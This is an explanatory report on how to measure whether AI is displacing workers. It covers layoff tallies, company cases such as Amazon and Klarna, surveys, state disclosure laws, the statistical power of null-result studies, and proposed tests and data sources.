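The label also covers two different situations. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told IT Brew's *AI* (2026) that it includes jobs that AI replaces directly and jobs that companies cut in other areas to concentrate on AI. The software company Autodesk gave the second kind of reason in 2025, when it cut about 1,350 jobs, or 9 percent of its workforce, partly to move money into AI (Fortune, 2025). If a company closes a marketing team to pay for data centers, AI is a cause of the layoffs in the ordinary sense, but no machine has taken over the marketing. Those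 jobs don't count as displaced under the definition used for the telephone operators. Challenger made the same distinction in April 2026, when he said that whether or not AI was replacing individual jobs, it was taking the money for them (quoted in CME Group, 2026).

### Why employers might exaggerate or hide AI's role

Blaming AI can make layoffs look to investors like a gain in efficiency rather than a result of overhiring or weak sales. Investors have sometimes rewarded even loose connections to the technology. Shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose about 600 percent after it announced a shift toward AI, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs*. One executive told Fortune (2026) that companies using AI as a cover for mass layoffs were being shortsighted. Such companies could plausibly be hiding overhiring, since Challenger's report for 2025 attributed job losses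 in technology to both AI and years of excessive hiring.

Other employers have reasons not to mention AI. Andy Challenger told the trade publication CFO Dive that some avoid it because they do not want the publicity, as HR Dive reported. He also warned in Axios' *CEOs shift messaging around AI and layoffs* (2026) that a reputation for replacing people with software can damage a company. Axios published his warning in August 2026, at the start of three months in which few employers cited AI. Companies may have become more careful about what they said, but a lull in large announcements would produce the same pattern.

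Some employers do not know that AI contributed to their layoffs. If a bank's chatbot takes over calls that an outside call center used to answer, the call center lays off staff because it has lost a contract. Challenger would have no reason to count these layoffs under anything but contract losses, a category that covered 16,797 cuts in 2025. French manufacturers that lost orders to rivals with robots were in a similar position.

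Even a candid explanation can be a poor measure of AI's effect. Suppose a company has 1,000 workers, and a 10 percent fall in sales means it needs only 900. It also introduces AI tools that let it manage with 850, so it lays off 150 people, 50 of them because of AI. In a tally based on employers' stated reasons, all 150 layoffs will be counted as AI-related if the announcement mentions only AI, and none will be if it mentions only weak sales. Managers have to guess how many people they would have dismissed without the technology.

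### Amazon, Klarna and Procter & Gamble

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff in June 2025 that he expected AI to reduce the number of corporate employees over the next few years. When Amazon announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts that October, it told staff in a memo that AI was the most transformative technology since the internet and that the company needed to be leaner. Two days later, Jassy told analysts that AI had not really driven the cuts, at least not yet, and blamed layers of management added during rapid growth. That explanation is believable, since Amazon's total workforce had doubled between 2019 and 2021. The company announced another 16,000 corporate cuts in January 2026. Whether a researcher classified the October layoffs as AI or restructuring could have depended on whether they used the memo or Jassy's remarks to analysts.

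Klarna, a Swedish payments company, became a popular example of AI replacing office workers. It stopped most hiring in late 2023 and let its workforce shrink as people left, and its chief executive gave AI much of the credit. But investors had cut their valuation of the company from about $46 billion in 2021 to less than $7 billion in 2022, and it had laid off about a tenth of its staff in May 2022, before ChatGPT existed. It was also preparing to go public, which gave it a reason to advertise its use of AI. HR Dive reported that in May 2025 Klarna slowed its AI-driven cuts because it had concluded they had gone too far, and began recruiting people for customer service again.

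Klarna's total headcount kept falling after its reversal and was below 3,000 by late 2025, so commentators who took the reversal as proof that AI could not do the work went too far. AI probably replaced some of the staff, and pressure to cut costs would probably have removed others anyway. Layoff counts exclude jobs that disappear because a company does not replace people who leave, even if the company is honest about the reason.

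In November 2026 the consumer goods maker Procter & Gamble announced that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, and named AI among the reasons. It was already cutting up to 7,000 office jobs under a plan from June 2025. The new plan probably had a large effect on Challenger's November figures. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies that month. It also lists 15,790 cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. If Challenger attributed all the planned cuts to AI, one company could account for more than half of the month's AI total.

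It is too early to know what Procter & Gamble will do, and it may not need to lay off many people. If 6 percent of its workers leave each year and it replaces none of them, its workforce will be 22 percent smaller after four years. The November total would then include thousands of jobs that end gradually by 2030 through retirements and resignations.

### Surveys of businesses and workers

Surveys avoid some of these problems because respondents are not speaking to investors or the press. In an August 2025 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, about 1 percent of service firms in its region reported laying off workers because of AI in the previous six months. This suggests such layoffs were rare among ordinary employers at the time. But the figure is a share of firms, not of workers, so a restaurant with ten employees counts as much as a bank with ten thousand. AI models have also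 become much more capable since the survey.

Workers report far more job losses to AI than employers do. In a YouGov poll in August 2026, about 3 percent of respondents said they had lost a job to AI. In a labor force of about 170 million, 3 percent would be 5.1 million people, about 24 times the 214,218 cuts that Challenger has linked to AI since 2023.

Some of that difference is real, since workers can report losses at small companies and in freelance work that Challenger would never hear about. But employees usually know less than their managers about why a job ended, and news coverage may lead them to suspect AI. Careless answers can also distort small percentages in polls. If 1 percent of people had lost a job to AI and 2 percent of everyone else chose that answer by mistake, the poll would show about 3 percent. The poll is therefore weak evidence of how many people AI has displaced,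 though it shows that few people believe they have lost a job to AI.

### Disclosure rules

New York was the first state to ask employers directly whether automation contributed to their layoffs. Companies planning a mass layoff must file a notice under the state's version of the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act. Since March 2025 the notice has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed, and employers that tick it must name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year and none ticked it, according to the National Law Review. Challenger counted 109,030 announced job cuts in New York in 2025. If AI's share there had matched the national 4.5 percent, employers would have attributed about 4,900 of those cuts to AI.

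The two sources are not fully comparable, because Challenger sometimes assigns cuts to the state where a company is headquartered, and small layoffs do not require a notice. Still, if employers were applying the question as broadly as it is worded, it is hard to believe that none would have ticked the box. An employment lawyer quoted in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) said that without clear guidance on what counts, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox." Companies may have been reluctant to cite AI on a government form, or they may have exaggerated its role elsewhere.

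Several newer rules ask for more.

| Rule | What employers would report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Whether job cuts in a WARN notice are related to AI or other technological change | In force since October 2026 |
| California's SB 951 | Number, occupation and location of the layoffs, the functions automated and the type of system | Signed in September 2026, takes effect in July 2027 |
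| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Yearly estimates of workers displaced, workers hired and vacancies left unfilled because of AI | Passed by the legislature; the governor has until the end of 2026 to sign or veto it |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, reported to the Department of Labor | Introduced in the Senate in 2025 and the House in June 2026, not enacted |

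California's law applies only to mass layoffs (50 or more people within 30 days), relocations and closures at sites with at least 75 workers. An earlier draft, described in a California Legislature analysis, would also have required employers to give notice when AI led them to stop hiring for a job. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), instead requires a state agency to study the question and report by January 2028. The law will therefore not cover the slower hiring that seems to account for most of the losses among young workers.

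The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require reports from publicly traded companies and those with more than 50 employees, including on vacancies that a company decides not to fill. If the governor signs it, the first reports will be due on March 1, 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026).

Both states would still ask employers to judge the cause, and identical companies could give different answers because of the wording. The New York bill counts workers displaced "due in full or in part" to AI. The hypothetical company that laid off 150 people could report all 150, since AI played some part in the decision, or only the 50 it would otherwise have kept. In California it would have to decide whether a cause responsible for a third of the layoffs was "substantial," and would report nothing if it decided the cause was not.

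Disclosure would be more useful if employers reported facts that others could check and left researchers to estimate AI's effect. Employers would report when each AI system came into use, for which tasks, and how many employees, contractors, new hires and departures each occupation had before and after. They would also need to report sales or output, so that researchers could allow for weak demand. They would have to list jobs whose tasks AI had taken over separately from jobs cut to pay for AI. Companies that do not use AI would have to file the same information to provide a comparison group. A later report would have to show how many of the announced cuts had taken place.

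## Data and tests for detecting displacement by AI

Until employers report displacement by AI, researchers have to look for it in surveys, payroll records and job advertisements. Studies of the whole American economy have mostly found no clear effect of AI on jobs, while some studies of young workers and of industries exposed to AI have found one. Both findings can be right, because AI use so far would probably have only a small effect, which economy-wide studies could easily miss.

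### Economy-wide studies

Most of these studies test whether employment or unemployment has changed more in occupations with high AI exposure than in others. In October 2025, Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* found no sign of such a difference. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but the acceleration had begun before generative AI spread. The Lab later extended its analysis to early 2026 and still found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

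Bharat Chandar, one of the three economists behind the payroll study of young workers, also tracked jobs exposed to AI across the whole economy in 2025 and found no clear decline relative to other jobs. The two results are compatible because young workers hold only a small share of the exposed jobs. In *AI and Labor Markets*, a review from that October, Chandar (2025) still described enormous uncertainty about how AI would affect work.

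A study can also miss an effect because its exposure score picks out the wrong occupations. Eckhardt and Goldschlag guarded against this in the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Jobs* (2025) by using five scores from four research papers, and their findings were similar with all five. Some of the alternative scores showed slightly higher unemployment in exposed occupations, but Eckhardt and Goldschlag did not take this as evidence that AI was the cause. In March 2026, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic used a score based on how people use Claude and also found no clear effect.

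Chen, Kane and colleagues (2025), in *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, found that earnings in occupations exposed to AI rose after ChatGPT's release. AI may have made these workers more productive, but average pay also rises when employers stop hiring beginners. If an occupation has 90 experienced workers earning $40 an hour and 10 beginners earning $20, losing five beginners raises average pay by 2.5 percent even if no one gets a raise.

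Executives report little effect so far. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years. On average, they expected it to cut employment by 0.7 percent over the next three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5 percent. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve, called the labor market effects so far small and somewhat mixed in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review mostly completed in June 2026. They thought that most of the transition was still to come.

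### How large an effect these studies could miss

The statistical power of a study is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. A study with low power will usually find no effect whether or not AI is displacing people. Judging the power of the economy-wide studies requires a rough estimate of how much labor AI could have saved by now.

The best American figures on generative AI use at work come from a regular survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming. Between late 2024 and mid-2026, workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their hours using generative AI and reported that it saved them 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours. By their estimate, each hour of use saved a little over 20 minutes.

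Suppose workers spend an average of 5 percent of their hours using AI, which saves them 1.8 percent of their hours. If output stays the same and employers cut jobs in proportion to the hours saved, total employment falls by 1.8 percent, which would be nearly 3 million jobs in the United States. A researcher divides the workforce into three equal groups by exposure to AI and compares the most exposed group with the least exposed. If the most exposed workers spend 13 percent of their hours using AI and the least exposed spend none, employment falls by 4.7 percent in the most exposed group and does not change in the least exposed group.

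A real comparison of this kind has a margin of error larger than that gap. Meng and Chen (2026) reran the Budget Lab's comparison in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, using monthly household survey data from early 2022 to early 2026. Employment in exposed occupations grew 1.3 percent faster than in the others, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −5.0 to +7.6 percent. The table uses that margin, about 6.3 points either way, to calculate the chance of a statistically significant result in the invented economy.

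| Share of hours spent with AI (most exposed, middle and least exposed groups) | Saved hours that become job cuts | Gap in employment | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13%, 2%, 0% | All | 4.7 points | 31% |
| 8%, 5%, 2% | All | 2.2 points | 10% |
| 13%, 2%, 0% | One-fifth | 0.9 points | 6% |

Even in the first row, the researcher would probably report no clear effect. Spreading the same amount of AI use more evenly makes the gap harder to see, although just as many people lose their jobs. In the last row, the chance of detection is barely above 5 percent, which is the chance of a false alarm when AI has no effect. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the largest gap, the researcher would need to cut the margin of error almost in half, which requires nearly four times as much independent data.

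Unemployment is an even less sensitive measure, because people do not stay unemployed indefinitely. Suppose an occupation loses 1,000 jobs a month, a quarter of those losses leave someone unemployed, and 45 percent of the unemployed find work or stop looking each month. After three years, 36,000 jobs are gone, but only about 560 people are unemployed as a result. Meng and Chen apply similar assumptions to the Anthropic study, whose researchers estimated they could detect a difference in unemployment rates of about one percentage point.

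Small savings of time can greatly reduce the number of young workers employed. If beginners are a tenth of an employer's staff, and the employer needs 2 percent less labor and makes the whole cut by hiring fewer beginners, their number falls by 20 percent. The size of the shortfall in the payroll data therefore does not rule out AI as the cause, even though the time saved across the whole economy is small.

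### What the null results rule out

Instead of asking whether the estimated effect differed from zero, Meng and Chen asked how large a loss of jobs the data could exclude. They assumed that

percentage change in employment ≈ −q × percentage of work time done with AI,

where q measures how strongly employment falls for each unit of AI time. If AI is involved in 10 percent of an occupation's work time and q is 0.36, employment falls by about 3.6 percent. That value of q is also their benchmark for full conversion, in which employers turn all the time that workers report saving into lower employment.

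In the Budget Lab comparison, the highest value of q compatible with the data was 0.39, which is above 0.36, so the null result cannot rule out full conversion. The same is true of Chandar's comparison, where the equivalent figures were 0.45 and 0.35. The data fit equally well with AI having no effect, and the best estimates pointed to slightly faster growth in exposed jobs, but these studies cannot prove that AI has not displaced workers.

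The narrow margin between 0.39 and 0.36 depends on several assumptions. Two are that AI has the same proportional effect in every occupation and that displaced workers do not move into the comparison occupations. Such moves would widen the measured gap. Meng and Chen also assumed that the time people spend with AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score. If it rose at least 10 percent more steeply, the data would rule out full conversion. Across 22 broad groups of occupations, however, it seemed to rise only about a quarter as steeply. If the same is true of detailed occupations, exposed and unexposed workers differ much less in their use of AI than assumed, and the null results are even less informative.

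Displacement could exceed the level implied by full conversion, because the survey measures only the time workers spend using AI. When a chatbot answers customers without an employee's involvement, nobody reports using AI or saving time, but the company may need fewer people.

### Industries that use the most AI

By late 2026, some industry-level evidence had begun to suggest that AI was affecting the labor market. A year earlier, Goldman Sachs had found no relationship between AI exposure and labor market outcomes across the economy (Fortune, 2025). In an October 2026 analysis, the bank found that unemployment was higher in service industries that used more AI, a statistically significant relationship. Employment growth was slightly weaker in those industries, but that difference could have been due to chance, according to Zhao's report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. By December,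 the bank also described a significant relationship between AI and payroll growth outside manufacturing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*).

*There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times article that presented the Goldman evidence alongside productivity figures. Eric Basmajian, a financial researcher, had calculated that trend productivity growth in information, professional services and finance had risen from 2.2 to 5.0 percent since 2022. These industries are the heaviest users of AI, but the Financial Times cautioned that faster productivity growth might only reflect lower headcount. Companies shrinking after the pandemic hiring boom could produce the same figures.

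Results also vary with the measure of AI and the industries included. In August 2026, Bank of America economists found that employment in the most exposed industries had been flat since ChatGPT's release, while employment in the least exposed had grown about 2 percent. Across all 206 individual industries, they found almost no correlation between exposure and employment growth, according to an earlier Wallstreetcn report. They also found no clear relationship between AI use and the demand for labor in the first half of 2026. Goldman's result uses later data and covers services, so the effect it found may have emerged since then, or it may depend on a few industries.

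Other causes also affected these comparisons. Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs attributed the general slowdown in job growth in late 2025 to tariff uncertainty and lower immigration. Neither would obviously reduce office employment the most. If lower immigration slowed job growth in construction and farming, for example, industries with little AI exposure would look weaker, and the comparison would hide some of AI's effect.

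The relationship is much weaker outside the United States. The Financial Times treated it as specific to that country, whereas Goldman had concluded in August that American conclusions "hold globally," according to PYMNTS's *Goldman Finds Entry-Level Workers More Vulnerable to AI Displacement*. They differ partly because Goldman looked at narrower industries. The Chinese news site ifeng reported that employment in information and communication services was still near or above its long-run trend outside the United States. But call center employment was 39 percent below trend in the United States, 33 percent below in Canada and 27 percent below in Germany.

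Call centers are a plausible place to look for displacement, since chatbots can already do much of the work. But companies have been moving call centers to cheaper countries for decades, so a fall in employment below its old trend does not show how many of the missing jobs software replaced.

Lower use of AI in Europe does not fully explain the weaker results there. In 2026, 43 percent of American workers used AI for their jobs, compared with an average of 32 percent in the European countries surveyed by the St. Louis Fed. If effects were proportional to the share of workers using AI, the European effect should be about three-quarters as large as the American one. A smaller effect would be harder to detect, and Europeans may also use AI less intensively. But if the effect is absent in broad European industries, something specific to the United States probably explains part of the American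 pattern.

### Studies that observe adoption

A more direct approach is to compare employers that have adopted AI with similar employers that have not. Three studies that try this reach different conclusions.

In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard combined surveys about AI use with employment records and compared workplaces that encouraged AI use with those that did not. Fewer young people were working in exposed occupations, but according to Meng and Chen, the decline was not concentrated in the workplaces that encouraged AI. If AI were the main cause in Denmark, those workplaces should have cut back more than others, so this finding counts against that explanation.

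The Danish data can also rule out smaller effects than the American comparisons. Employers' encouragement raised the share of workers using AI by about 35 percentage points, and users saved about 3 percent of their time, so workplaces that encouraged AI use should have needed about 1 percent less labor than the others. Young workers made up about 8 percent of staff, and the data ruled out a fall of more than 0.33 percentage points in that share. Meng and Chen calculate that if only young workers lost jobs, the losses could have equaled at most about a third of the time saved. This limit does not hold if older workers also lost jobs, or if people who took up AI because their employer encouraged it saved less time than other users.

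Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger studied American firms using résumés and job advertisements. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to integrate generative AI into its business, and found that adopters slowed their hiring of junior workers. Baird and colleagues studied firms that had adopted GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, and found that adoption was associated with more entry-level hiring of software engineers.

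These studies define adoption in very different ways. A Danish employer that encourages staff to use a chatbot may not have changed how it organizes work. An American firm that hires a specialist to build AI into its operations probably intends to change more, and may be trying to replace some tasks entirely. A firm that buys Copilot is giving a tool to programmers it plans to keep.

Firms that adopt AI may also differ from others in ways that affect hiring, as with the French manufacturers that bought robots. A software company that has just raised money, for example, may buy Copilot licenses for the engineers it is about to recruit. A company under pressure to cut costs may hire an AI specialist and freeze junior recruitment before the specialist has automated anything. And more hiring at firms that use Copilot could come with job losses at their rivals.

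### Five tests

Several tests together could separate the effects of AI from other causes, though no single comparison can. Researchers first have to know when an employer adopted AI to tell which earlier trends to check and whether hiring changed afterward.

| Test | Result that would favor AI | Result that would favor a rival cause |
|---|---|---|
| Date each employer's adoption | Hiring weakens after adoption, at different times in different firms | Hiring for exposed jobs weakens at the same time whether or not a firm uses AI |
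| Check earlier trends and past recessions | The gap opens after adoption and is larger than in comparable earlier periods | A similar gap opened before generative AI existed |
| Measure hiring and exits separately | Firms replace fewer leavers, or dismiss more people, specifically in the tasks AI has taken over | Hiring and resignations fall together in exposed and unexposed jobs |
| Compare countries with different interest-rate paths | Exposed jobs weaken where AI use is high, even if rates stayed low | Exposed jobs weaken where rates rose, even if AI use is low |
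| Fix the analysis in advance | A gap of the predicted size appears in new data | The gap closes when the rival cause fades, as its supporters predicted |

When telephone exchanges were automated, each city switched on a known date, which made the effect on jobs easier to measure. AI adoption has no such date, since employees may use a chatbot for months before their employer buys it. Researchers could instead compare firms that got AI at different times for reasons unrelated to hiring. Suppose a software supplier adds an AI assistant when customers renew their contracts, and some contracts expire in 2025 and others in 2027. If junior hiring fell by 10 percent at firms that renewed in 2025 and by 3 percent at firms still waiting, the estimated effect would be a drop of 7 percentage points. If it fell by 10 percent in both groups, the assistant would be an unlikely cause, unless the waiting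 firms had cut hiring in anticipation of getting it or lost business to rivals that already had it.

**Earlier trends and recessions.** Comparison with earlier trends can weaken apparent evidence of displacement, as Meng and Chen show. Across 686 occupations, they found that employment growth from May 2022 to May 2025 was about 2.7 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of additional exposure to AI, a statistically significant gap. But the gap was already 1.6 points from 2016 to 2019, before generative AI, and the difference between the two periods could be due to chance. When they compared only occupations within the same broad group, such as office work, the 2022 to 2025 gap shrank to 0.7 points and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

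Chandar's comparison passes the usual test for a pre-trend, but not convincingly. The equivalent gap from 2015 to 2017 was −3.9 percent, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.9 percent. That interval includes zero, but it also includes a decline larger than full conversion would produce.

The next recession could make displacement by AI harder to detect. Goldman found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (reported in Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). If that happens again, AI and weak demand will eliminate jobs at the same time, and researchers will have to watch the recovery to tell the two apart. If firms that adopted AI increase their output again without refilling the jobs exposed to it, while similar firms without AI do refill them, AI is the more likely cause.

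In its October report, Goldman examined 25 occupations that earlier technology had hit hardest, including photo processors, file clerks, telephone operators and bank tellers. Employment in them fell by an average of 25 percent in five years. More people left or lost their jobs in 19 of the occupations, with separation rates rising by 3.8 percentage points on average. Hiring rates fell in 13, by an average of 0.7 points. Zhao reports that separations contributed more than changes in hiring to the fall in employment in 17 of the 25.

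The recent decline among young workers looks different because it comes from slower hiring rather than more people leaving. This is a reason for caution about blaming AI, but not strong evidence against AI as the cause. Goldman chose occupations that technology had already severely damaged, so they may show a late stage of displacement. Employers who are unsure what AI will be able to do next year might stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. If AI takes over more work, exits from exposed jobs should eventually rise even where demand for an employer's products is steady.

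Counting hires and exits also misses jobs that keep their titles while their tasks change. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* used language models to identify the tasks in more than 9 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. From the third quarter of 2023, 52 percent of the decline in average exposure to AI came from firms moving hiring away from exposed jobs, and another 39 percent came from advertisements for similar jobs that listed fewer tasks AI could do. A fixed exposure score would treat a redesigned job as still fully exposed. But the study found that average exposure had already begun to fall after early 2022, so AI may not have started the shift.

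**Countries and interest rates.** The ideal comparison would include a country where AI use was high but interest rates had stayed low. Suppose jobs exposed to AI fall behind others by 10 points in a country with high AI use and rising rates, 8 points in one with high use and steady rates, and 2 points in one with low use and rising rates. AI would be the better explanation for most of the gap. If the last two figures were reversed, interest rates would be the better explanation.

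Comparing countries does not easily separate the effects of AI from those of interest rates. Japan kept its policy rate below zero until March 2024, long after the United States and Europe had begun raising theirs, but it has also been slow to adopt AI. If jobs exposed to AI did not weaken there, that would be consistent with both explanations. Researchers would need data from many countries and good measures of how intensively each uses AI, and would have to account for differences in immigration, pandemic hiring and employment law.

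Fixing the analysis in advance keeps researchers from choosing among the many possible exposure scores, age groups, starting dates and comparison groups based on the results. If AI had no effect, 20 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level would have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one significant result. Real tests overlap, so the chance would be lower, but still far above 5 percent. A skeptic could also search for a specification in which the effect disappears.

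Meng and Chen disclose that they chose which occupations to include, and how to match and weight them, after seeing the relevant results. An earlier version of one calculation seemed to rule out full conversion, but it no longer did so when they increased the number of random simulations from 499 to nearly 2 million.

Researchers could publish their chosen group, outcome and method before the next year of data appears, along with the smallest effect they consider important. Supporters of each explanation could also commit to a forecast. If higher interest rates caused the hiring gap, for instance, it should narrow within a stated time after rates fall. If the data neither show the predicted gap nor rule out an important effect, the result is inconclusive.

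### New sources of data

The measures of AI use needed for these tests have improved quickly, but each covers only part of the economy. By late 2026, 25 percent of American workplaces used AI, according to the Census Bureau survey that Lichtenberg cites. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey of executives, 69 percent of firms did. The Census figure counts many very small workplaces, while the executive survey covers firms in four countries. Neither percentage measures how much work AI does. Executives in the second survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

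Changes to surveys can look like changes in the economy. In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use to cover any business function, so earlier figures are not directly comparable with later ones. A researcher who ignored this could mistake the effect of the new wording for a surge in adoption and then compare its timing with that of a change in hiring.

Every quarter, the survey by Bick and colleagues measures hours of AI use and time saved, which is closer to the data needed to study displacement. But it relies on workers' own estimates and reports AI hours only for broad groups of occupations. Programmers are in the same group as people who maintain computer networks, though the two may use AI very differently.

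Private companies have more detailed records. The payment company Ramp can see which AI services its business customers buy, and Anthropic publishes data on the tasks people give to Claude. Such records can show when a firm began paying for AI or what its users do with it, but each company's customers may be unusual. The records also leave out much of what happens after adoption, such as whether an employee has stopped doing a task. The payroll data used by Brynjolfsson and colleagues show employment but not which employers use AI.

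Linking these sources would help more than collecting another set of exposure scores. Statistical agencies could match their business surveys to payroll and tax records to assemble many of the facts that better disclosure rules would provide, without publishing information about individual firms. They would also need to collect data on hours of AI use by detailed occupation. At an event held by the Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, the economist Jed Kolko urged researchers to contribute to such shared data. Even a linked dataset would miss work that a firm moved from contractors to AI, unless it also recorded the firm's spending on outside services.
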